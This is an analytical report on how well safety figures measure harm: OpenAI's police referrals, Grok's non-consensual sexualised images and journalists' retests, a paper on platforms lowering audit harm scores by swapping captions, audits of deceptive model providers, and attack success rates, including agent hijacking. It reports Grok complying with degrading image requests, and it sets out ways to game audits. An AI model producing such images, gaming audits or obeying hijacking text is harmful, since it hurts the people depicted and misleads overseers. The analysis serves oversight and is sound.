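OpenAI's automated systems flag conversations for possible violent threats, trained staff review them in context, and the most worrying cases are investigated further. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". On 30 October 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter and said they were helping to disrupt violent plans.

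Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not disclose the countries involved or the number of arrests, charges, users or conversations. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT faces EU’s toughest platform rules after 120 million users* put ChatGPT's worldwide audience at about 700 million weekly users in 2025. Using that older figure, OpenAI made roughly three referrals for every ten million weekly users. Whether that is many or few depends on how many users were planning violence, which is unknown.

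As evidence that the referrals help, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. If those dates are right, he entered custody around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and the case isn't among the 200. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases can show that referrals sometimes lead to police action, but not how often they do or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

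News coverage gave the claim little scrutiny. Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026) repeats the number and the statement that the warnings helped foil violent plans, attributing both to OpenAI without describing the evidence. The small blog Bot Mutiny was more careful, and its *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that readers cannot check the figure independently.

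A count of referrals also leaves out cases in which the company saw a warning and decided not to act. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts, and management decided not to tell the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Months later, she became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for the failure to alert the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). After such a case, a company has good reason to refer borderline conversations more readily, which would increase referrals even if the number of threats stayed the same.

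These counts could also fall for reasons unrelated to the threat. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new safeguard that lets ChatGPT end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. The safeguard may calm some users, but others may continue with another company's chatbot. OpenAI will then see less of what they intend and have fewer grounds for a referral.

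OpenAI planned to introduce this safeguard within weeks of the announcement, in the middle of the period that its first Community Safety Report will cover (July to December 2026). The report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. OpenAI says the report will discuss how effective its safeguards are, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data". As Rijo notes, the company hasn't committed to publishing the numbers of bans, referrals by country or chats ended.

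Outside tests can reveal failures that a company's own counts omit, because the testers know what should have happened. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that ChatGPT's teen version alerted parents late or never about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Infobae. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers reported 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's form and received one reply within two weeks. Testing police referrals this way would be much harder, since a convincing fake threat could send officers to somebody's home.

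### What would make the counts informative

The counts do show that both companies enforce their rules, and roughly how much work this involves. Each day, Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts and receives about 2,200 appeals, while OpenAI makes slightly more than two police referrals. But the workload can change even when the amount of harm doesn't. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's new classifier for child-abuse images flagged 48% fewer images in early tests and found just as many abusive ones. Reviewers would have about half as much to check, with no reduction in abuse.

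A reader would need a denominator, the reasons for bans, the share of bans made in error and the share of banned users who return to learn about misuse from these counts. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the companies it covers to report some of this. OpenAI's cover letter to its 2025 DSA report lists the required subjects, which include government orders, notices from users, complaints, automated tools and human moderators.

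A ban count should be reported with the number of active accounts, and preferably the number of people. Anthropic's hub gives neither. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government data requests and child-safety reports, but no ban count. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, but that number can't be used as the denominator for police referrals from all of ChatGPT worldwide.

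A breakdown of bans by the rule broken would separate weapons requests from payments made in the wrong country. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't provide one for the worldwide count, because its figures cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. They also run from May to December 2025, so they don't match the hub's half-years, and Anthropic says the EU's standard templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Even a full breakdown would partly reflect where a company looks for violations. In its 2024 report under the Act, OpenAI says its investigators search specific services for specific kinds of harm, such as scams. Assigning more investigators to scams would probably raise the number of scam bans.

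A company can publish an accuracy figure alongside its enforcement counts, as TikTok did when it reported 99.2% in its announcement of a DSA report. For bans, a useful figure would come from independent reviewers who examine a random sample of all banned accounts, whether or not the users appealed. Finding missed violators requires a separate sample of accounts that the company did not ban.

Companies could report how many banned people return within, say, 30 days, and how long they keep their new accounts. The subjects listed in OpenAI's cover letter don't include this, and Anthropic's hub doesn't report it. Both companies appear to have some of the necessary data. OpenAI says it bans a user's other accounts, which requires linking them to one person, and Anthropic used internet addresses and request data to trace the 24,000 accounts to three companies. The rate would be a minimum, because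 a person who returns with a new device, payment card and connection looks like a new customer.

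## Grok's image restrictions and the tests that followed

Users can get around a ban by opening a new account, or around a restriction by switching to another product from the same company. Switching products is a particular risk with xAI's chatbot Grok, because people can reach it in several ways. On the social network X, which Elon Musk owns along with xAI, users can mention the Grok account in a post and get a public reply. They can also chat with Grok privately inside X, on Grok.com or in a separate app. In January 2026, X placed its tightest restrictions on the public replies, and journalists and researchers then tested how much difference the restrictions had made.

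### From the first images to the January restrictions

In 2025, xAI launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. According to Fortune (2026), the problem grew in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to modify pictures other people had posted. Users had it undress women and sometimes children in images that appeared publicly. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

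X's first step, on 9 January, was to limit the feature to paying users. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had altered, told Fortune (2026) that this left victims with the burden of reporting the images to the police. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images.

The main restrictions came on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's statement that the Grok account would no longer let any user edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through the Grok account or "Grok in X" in places where such pictures are illegal. Neither restriction mentions Grok.com or the separate app.

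By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California and the British media regulator Ofcom had opened investigations. Ofcom called the restrictions "a welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

### How researchers estimated three million images

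The most widely quoted measure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the non-profit that tested OpenAI's reporting form. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI classifier to help label them. The Center's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represented about 231 posted ones, so the Center estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

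These totals are less exact than they look. Sampling error puts the larger one between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not its lower end, and some sexualised images of children may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

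The classifier adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. It reportedly had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised. The true share of sexualised images would be about 59% if all of the classifier's errors were false alarms and about 72% if they were all misses. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one from sampling. A spokesperson for the Center told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", which should have removed some of these errors (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*).

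The definition of "sexualised" matters even more. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated that sexualised images of women made up 41% of Grok's images, or at least 1.8 million over nine days. At the other extreme, a researcher named Oh, cited by Fortune, found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The Times and Center estimates are much closer when both count only women, since the Center's total includes almost two million images of women, according to Newswav.

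Three million is probably too low an estimate of everything Grok produced, because the sample contains only public posts on X and omits private chats, the website and the app. It may still overestimate abuse, because a finished image doesn't show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. Someone who asked for a picture of themselves in a swimsuit could be among the three million.

### What X told the Indian government

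On 11 January, Indian government sources said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts after India's IT ministry complained about obscene content linked to Grok. The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026) adds that X admitted its mistake and promised to obey Indian law.

The 3,500 posts equal 0.12% of the Center's estimate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute, a rate at which Grok would have posted 3,500 in about 18 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to X because the estimate is worldwide and the complaint came from one country. But even if only 1% of the images concerned India, X would have blocked about one in nine of them.

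The Center's sample is a better measure of removal than a count of blocked posts because it can be used to calculate the share of images that remained public. On 15 January, its researchers rechecked the 101 sexualised images of children and found 29 still public, according to Holyrood. Because the sample was random, this suggests that about 6,700 such images were still on X, though sampling error alone means the number could be between 4,500 and 9,600. X may have removed the other 72 images in the sample, or the users who requested them may have deleted some.

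### Whether output on X fell

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the best evidence of a reduction. The group measured Grok's public images on X again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. A change of definition is unlikely to explain so large a fall, because the same organisation measured the same product both times.

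The timing makes the cause of the fall less clear. X announced its main restrictions late on 14 January, so most or all of the fall came before the announcement. The limit to paying users may have caused it, or X may have introduced the new safeguards before announcing them. Kapoor reports that the Commission had taken note of "additional measures" before X published its statement. The share also doesn't measure volume. If the paid-only limit reduced the total number of images, the number of sexualised ones fell proportionally more than their share did.

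### The Reuters retest

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok by submitting photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the subjects had not consented. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results.

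Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it fulfilled 29 of 43 requests (67%). The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

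X and xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results. xAI repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

The test shows that the chatbot still readily made such images after the announcement, for people who simply asked. A handful of successes would have shown a gap in the safeguards, and 74 are too many to be a rare lapse. The test can't show how often Grok fulfils such requests from ordinary users, because the reporters chose their requests rather than sampling real ones at random. Some requests also followed others in the same conversation. Grok may have been more likely to agree to a request after agreeing to an earlier one, so the 98 requests provide less information than 98 separate trials would.

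The decline from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. Even if all the requests were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The two batches may also have differed in difficulty, and the companies did not say whether they had changed anything in between. Testers could measure a trend by sending the same requests in every period, each in a new conversation and in random order. A round before 14 January would have been especially useful, because without one the test cannot show how much difference the restrictions made.

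The 24 unfulfilled requests are also ambiguous. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or produced an apparently AI-generated picture of somebody else. Some of these may have been technical faults, so counting all 24 as refusals could make the safeguards look better than they were.

The comparison with other companies' products is more convincing. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Differences in the requests therefore can't explain much of the gap between Grok and the other products, and refusing such requests was clearly feasible.

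The tests do not prove that X broke its promise, which was narrower than a reader of the announcement might have assumed. The reporters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images that X had said it would stop. X's second measure applied only where such images are illegal, and X did not name the places. According to Ofcom (2026), creating them became unlawful in the UK on 6 February, which was after both tests.

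### The website and the app

Restrictions on X appeared to have little effect on what Grok produced elsewhere. AI Forensics found that the website and the app could generate far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the group analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The group also found images of people who appeared to be minors and flagged them to French regulators.

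Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day. Grok declined, saying that xAI had blocked such images of real people. A single refusal is weak evidence of how Grok handles other requests, and a chatbot's account of its own safeguards doesn't show whether they work. xAI sent Euronews an automated reply that again read "legacy media lies".

Grok's public account on X is the easiest place to count images, because every result is a post that researchers can sample. Grok's website keeps images private by default, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. If the account refuses a request, the user can make the image on the website and post it on X themselves, and a researcher who monitors only the Grok account will miss it. In June, IBTimes UK reported that the magazine WIRED had searched hundreds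 of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos that the people shown had not agreed to. Some of the material had appeared on X only days earlier.

These findings show that users could move, but not how many did. Grok Imagine already offered adult content before the restrictions, and AI Forensics has no December count of the website's images to compare with January's. The conversations it analysed may also differ from the ones users kept private.

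The Center's estimate implies about 270,000 sexualised images a day on X. If the restrictions removed 220,000 of them, the real reduction would depend on how many moved to the website or the app. It would be 198,000 a day if a tenth moved, and 22,000 if nine tenths did. The public account would look the same in both cases. xAI could settle the question by publishing the number of images made on each product before and after 14 January.

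Moving an image from a public reply to a private chat may still reduce harm, because fewer strangers see it and it doesn't appear beneath the victim's post. A fall in public posts is reasonable evidence that the images are spreading less, but not that people are making fewer of them.

### The investigations up to December 2026

Ofcom explained in February that it could investigate whether X had limited the spread of illegal images on its network, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. British law therefore drew almost the same boundary as X's restrictions, and Ofcom's powers covered X, where output had fallen.

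Ofcom also planned its own retest, which Digital Policy Alert describes as a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X. It was scheduled for February and March, and researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. By October, Ofcom had made no finding on whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

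The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and whether it submitted a risk report beforehand, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle described the outcome as still open. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child-abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, EU law required X to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If platforms can choose which products to assess, they can report a low risk by leaving out a dangerous one.

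X has also limited what outsiders can check. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* recounts that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, asked X for data in June 2025 to study tools that undress people in photographs, and that X refused. The European Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban applies to the systems themselves, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Moving the images from a public account to a private app would therefore not avoid the ban. But the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the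 EU were still accessible on the day it took effect, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports. Even a complete count of Grok's images would miss people who had switched to those websites.

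## A harm score that a platform can lower without reducing harm

The restrictions on Grok may have moved harmful images from one product to another. A platform can also lower its harm score by choosing which version of a harmful item people see. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically for recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees.

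Suppose a regulator runs a detector over everything a platform recommends to children and averages the scores, which go from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The platform has two copies of a hateful video with different captions, and the detector scores one copy 0.85 and the other 0.10. If the platform recommends the low-scoring copy instead of the high-scoring one, the video adds 88% less to the average, even though children see the same video.

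Platforms already make many choices of this kind, such as picking thumbnails, generating summaries, deciding which of several duplicates to rank highest, and filling in the labels that auditing software reads. Even if nobody intends it, a recommender that maximises viewing time while keeping the score under a limit will come to favour low-scoring captions, because they let it show more of the popular material without exceeding the limit.

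### What regulators ask platforms to measure

Burnat and Davidson report that Ofcom's 2025 consultation recommended collecting safety metrics whenever a platform tests a change to its recommender, and called "gaming" a major risk. Ofcom meant gaming by users who manipulate the rankings, but Burnat and Davidson extend the term to the platform itself. They also cite the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025). The Commission calls the guidelines a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether platforms meet their duties to minors under the DSA, and asks platforms to test their recommenders regularly.

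The measures in these documents differ from the paper's average detector score. Ofcom's draft code of June 2026 asks platforms to count the items they identified as illegal after a complaint during the test, and to record how often each item appeared and how many users saw it. The Commission's passage on testing prioritises metrics of accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness. The audit that Burnat and Davidson analyse is a plausible design, but neither regulator has adopted it.

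But Ofcom's complaint-based count could have a similar weakness. Suppose a platform shows an illegal post 100,000 times and one viewer complains, so the platform records 100,000 appearances. If it instead spreads those appearances evenly over ten copies of the post and only one copy draws a complaint, it records 10,000, unless it searches for the other copies. Ofcom proposed in 2025 that platforms should not recommend material with signs of illegality until someone has reviewed it. If platforms use a detector to find those signs, a copy that the detector misses would escape this rule too.

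Platforms have growing reasons to want good figures. In May, Ofcom (2026) stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube because they had not explained how they would make their feeds safe for children. Both companies said their feeds were already safe, according to LBC. Ofcom's own survey found that about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 had experienced harmful content online, roughly as many as before new safety duties took effect in July 2025. This figure doesn't depend on a detector, so changing captions would not improve it. But the survey covers the whole internet, so it can't show whether either company's feed is safe.

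In November, Ofcom announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would recommend that certain platforms remove illegal content from children's feeds, once the measures have passed through Parliament. Checking compliance will require estimating what remains in those feeds.

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms could use audits under the DSA to legitimise their practices. They wanted concrete audit procedures instead of general promises of transparency. Burnat and Davidson add the complication that publishing a concrete procedure also gives the platform something precise to optimise against.

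### The audit as a game

In the paper's model, the auditor first publishes the scoring rule and a maximum permitted score, the *audit budget*. The platform then chooses what to recommend. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other responds.

A *semantic class* is a set of versions that the auditor's rules treat as having the same meaning, such as one video with several captions. In the simplest case, all versions in a class are equally harmful. Write h(v) = 1 if version v is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, m(v) for its detector score, and x(v) for the share of recommendations that the platform gives it. The list of all these shares, x, is the platform's strategy. Two sums over all versions then describe the audit:

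H(x) = Σ x(v) h(v)

M(x) = Σ x(v) m(v)

The *harmful exposure* H(x) is the share of recommendations that are harmful. The metric M(x) is the average detector score. The regulator wants H to be low but observes only M, and the platform passes if M is within the budget.

Burnat and Davidson want the metric M to have two properties. The first, *manipulation invariance*, means that swapping one version for another in the same class never changes the score. In symbols, if strategies x and x′ give every class the same total share, then M(x) = M(x′). The average detector score lacks this property whenever two versions in one class have different scores.

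*Certification* means that a low score guarantees low exposure. There must be constants γ and β such that, for every strategy the platform could choose,

H(x) ≤ γM(x) + β

With β = 1, the inequality holds for any metric, because exposure can never exceed 1. The guarantee is useful only if the right-hand side is below 1 at the permitted score and the auditor can derive the constants from the published class scores before the platform moves.

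### Scoring every version at the maximum of its class

The paper's main example has four harmless items, which score from 0.05 to 0.14, and three harmful items, each in an original and an altered version.

| Harmful item | Score of original | Score of altered version | Maximum of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| H2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The audit budget is 0.20. With the ordinary metric, the lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, so each percentage point of harmful exposure adds at least 0.001 to the average. Harmful exposure can therefore be at most 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of all recommendations. Since exposure can't exceed 100% anyway, the audit doesn't limit it. The platform could recommend only the altered version of H2, which would make harmful exposure 100% with a score of 0.10, half the budget.

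Burnat and Davidson fix this by giving every version the highest score of any version in its class. They call this the *semantic envelope*. Every version of H2 now scores 0.85, whatever its caption, and no harmful version scores lower. Exposure on a platform that passes is therefore at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, which means that no more than 23.5% of its recommendations show harmful material.

The repair works without improving the detector. The detector has to recognise only one version of each harmful item, and the auditor then applies that result to the other versions. Swapping captions no longer lowers the score, so to lower it the platform has to recommend less from the high-scoring classes.

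Using the class average would also make swapping pointless, since all versions of an item would get the same score, but the guarantee would be weaker. The lowest class average among the harmful items is 0.475, for H2, which gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.475 = 0.421. Low-scoring versions can also dilute an average. If H2 had nine altered versions scoring 0.10 instead of one, its maximum would still be 0.85, but its average would be 0.175 and the ceiling would rise to 1.14, again guaranteeing nothing.

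Suppose an auditor wants one score per class and won't score any version below its detector score. The lowest class score that meets both conditions is the highest detector score in the class, which is the score the envelope assigns.

### The cost in false alarms

The same rule spreads the detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly gives a high score to one version of a harmless item, the rule assigns that score to every version. A news report on racist abuse might score 0.10 under most headlines and 0.90 under one that quotes a slur. The envelope would score the report 0.90 under every headline, the same as harmful item H3.

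Larger classes make this more likely. Suppose a detector has 98% specificity, so it wrongly flags 2% of harmless versions. If its errors were independent, a harmless class with 20 versions would have a 33% chance of containing at least one false alarm, and specificity would fall from 98% to 67% when counted by class. Versions of one item resemble one another, so errors probably cluster and the drop would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of versions.

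Such errors only raise the score, so the ceiling on harmful exposure still holds. But to stay within the budget, a platform would recommend fewer harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as reporting on hate speech, and the regulator would see a better score. This risk is realistic, since Burnat and Davidson note that detectors often misjudge harmless sentences that share wording with hateful ones. None of their experiments includes a harmless item whose score the repair raises, so they don't measure this effect.

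### The synthetic experiments

Burnat and Davidson measured no real platform. They invented catalogues of items, assigned each version a value to the platform (a stand-in for something like viewing time), and calculated the most valuable mix that would pass the audit. For the catalogue above, with a budget of 0.20, they obtained these results:

| Scoring rule | Guaranteed ceiling on harmful exposure | Exposure in the platform's best mix | Value to the platform |
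|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own score | 2.0 (no guarantee) | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Class average | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

Actual exposure under the class maximum is well below the ceiling because harmless items also use up the budget. The best mix is about 93% of a harmless item that scores 0.14 and 7% of H1, for an average of 0.20. The platform gets 18% less value than it could under the ordinary metric, so it has a clear reason to resist the change.

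They then generated 500 random catalogues, each with five harmless and five harmful classes. Average exposure was 100% under the ordinary metric, 11.6% under the class maximum, and 26.6% under the class average. The difference between the ordinary metric and the class maximum exceeded 76 percentage points in every catalogue.

The 500 repetitions are limited evidence because the program that generated the catalogues nearly guaranteed full exposure. It gave every harmful item an altered version with a low score and a slightly higher value to the platform. It also made every harmful class easy to recognise in at least one version, with class maximums of 0.75 or more. The experiment shows how large the problem can get under these conditions, but not how often they occur.

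In another example, Burnat and Davidson assigned invented scores to real sentences from HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test cases for hate-speech detectors. They built three harmful classes and one harmless class. Within each harmful class, they gave the most obvious sentence a score of 0.92 and the other two 0.644 and 0.368. Harmful exposure was 47.2% under the ordinary metric and 17.2% under the class maximum. The ordinary metric did less badly here because even the lowest-scoring harmful sentence was above the budget of 0.20, so the platform had to mix in harmless ones.

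The paper also includes several computer checks of the mathematics. One tested all 53,130 mixes of a six-version catalogue in steps of 5% and found none that broke the guarantee for the class maximum. Such checks make an error in the proofs less likely, but they can't show that the assumptions fit a real platform.

### Who decides that two versions are equivalent

The guarantee depends on the list of classes, which the auditor has to draw up. In the paper, the auditor lists the kinds of change it will consider, such as new spellings or captions, and the features that must stay the same, such as the target of an insult. Human reviewers or another published procedure then give each pair of versions a score for confidence that the two have the same meaning. The auditor links the pairs that score above a threshold, and all versions connected by links form a class.

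Links can form chains. If A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, the rules put A and D in one class, even if nobody has compared them and only one of them is harmful. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to publish the longest chain and the weakest link in each class.

A stricter threshold prevents some of these mistakes but can remove the audit's guarantee. In the six-version catalogue, a threshold of 0.70 keeps the two versions of H2 together, and the ceiling is 0.235. A threshold of 0.90 separates them, so the altered version forms its own class with a maximum of 0.10, and the ceiling returns to 2.0. Separating this one pair is enough to let the platform again fill the whole feed with harmful material and pass.

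Burnat and Davidson's results suggest that a platform should lobby against as many links as it can, because splitting a class can only lower scores or leave them unchanged. It could defend this by raising a reasonable concern, that careless links also penalise harmless posts. In the negotiation Burnat and Davidson sketch, however, the platform asks for more kinds of change to count as equivalent, or for a lower threshold. They conclude that genuine equivalences would gain it nothing, because the envelope already covers them.

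### Errors in the classes

A class can contain versions that differ in harm, or have the wrong label altogether. The paper allows for this by adding a term to the ceiling:

H(x) ≤ M(x)/α + η

Here M is calculated from the class maximums, and α is the lowest class maximum among the harmful classes. The new term, η, is the largest share of recommendations that could go to versions whose real harm differs from their label. If α is 0.90 and η is 0.18, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 rises from 0.222 to about 0.402.

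An average error rate is not a safe value for η, because even if reviewers mislabel only one version in a thousand, the platform can direct all its recommendations to that version. Burnat and Davidson therefore require a separate error bound for each version, from at least three reviewers per version. They estimate that checking a class of 20 versions would take about one hour of work at one judgement a minute.

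Three reviewers are too few for a useful statistical bound, however. Even if all three agree with the label, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for that version is 63%, which would put the ceiling in the example at about 0.85. Reaching the paper's figure of 18% would take 16 unanimous reviewers per version, or more than five hours for the class. The paper also lets an auditor treat a class as free of errors if a majority of reviewers confirms every version. This takes less time, but the guarantee holds only if the majority is right every time. Burnat and Davidson have not yet tried the procedure with real reviewers.

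### Versions outside the published list

The guarantee covers only the versions in the auditor's catalogue. If the platform can generate new versions by a known method, such as a fixed set of spelling changes, the auditor can add every possible result in advance, but it can't add every paraphrase or video edit that somebody might invent. A new version that nobody has linked to an existing class keeps its own score, and if that score is 0.10, the ceiling is again 2.0.

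There is a similar gap if the detector misses every version of a harmful item. With a class maximum of 0.05, the formula gives 0.20/0.05 = 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the maximum for each harmful class and leaving the poorly detected classes out of the overall guarantee until the detector improves. This is honest, but the guarantee would not limit how much of the feed comes from the excluded classes. The published list would also show the platform which kinds of harmful content its regulator can't detect.

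The paper does not cover several other ways to defeat an audit, including manipulation by users, sampling error and harmful content moving to other platforms. It proposes reanalysing a published audit next, which would provide the first real values for α and η.

### Audits that the audited party can anticipate

In a typical fairness audit, the auditor sends cases to a company's decision system and compares how often two groups get a favourable result. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), a company can often pass by falsifying a small number of answers. Suppose an auditor sends 500 loan applications from each group, and the system approves 60% of one and 45% of the other. If the auditor accepts a gap of five percentage points, the company needs to falsify only 50 of the 1,000 answers.

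The paper's defence is to hide canaries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, among the others. If 20 of the 1,000 questions are canaries and the company can't tell which, 50 falsified answers will include at least one canary about 64% of the time. If the company can recognise half of the canaries and avoid falsifying those answers, the chance drops to about 40%.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that receives all the questions before it has to answer any, which makes manipulation easier. The auditor compares the platform's answers with those of models it could reasonably expect for the task, and treats answers unlike any of them as suspect. This can expose crude manipulation, but a platform that knows what the auditor expects could choose false answers that fit those expectations.

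These methods would not detect the behaviour that Burnat and Davidson describe, because a platform that recommends low-scoring captions to everyone is showing the auditor its real feed. Scoring by class maximum can't help if the auditor sees a different feed from ordinary users, as when Meta cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run. An auditor who wants to rule out both would have to collect the feed through accounts that the platform can't recognise and score it by class.

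## Attack success rates and counts of blocked actions

Companies and researchers can test a chatbot's safeguards by attacking it themselves. They usually report the result as an *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that a judge counts as producing the forbidden behaviour. They cite a falling rate as evidence that a new safeguard works, and compare rates to argue that one model is safer than another. For AI systems that can take actions, such as moving money, a related figure is the number of forbidden actions that a guard blocked. Testers can change both figures a great deal without changing the system.

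### How testers arrive at a rate

An attack success rate has five ingredients:

- a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing website;
- a way of turning each request into an attack, which can be as simple as sending it unchanged;
- a number of tries per request;
- a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another AI model;
- a rule for combining the judge's verdicts into one number.

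Suppose a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and the judge marks 100 of the 5,000 responses as violations. The rate per try is 2%. If those violations came from 64 different requests, the tester can also report a rate of 64%, because 64 of the 100 requests worked at least once. This is about what one would expect if every try had an independent 2% chance of success. With a chance p per try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

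1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tries per request | 2% chance per try | 1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

A safeguard can halve an attack's success rate on a single try but hardly change the chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds. Which rate is relevant depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry without penalty needs only one success, while someone who loses their account after the first bad request may get only one try.

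Real attempts are less uniform than the formula assumes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested *agent hijacking*, in which text that an AI agent reads while working for a user makes it do something harmful. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate on five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. But some tasks were much harder than others, and retrying adds little where an attack almost never works.

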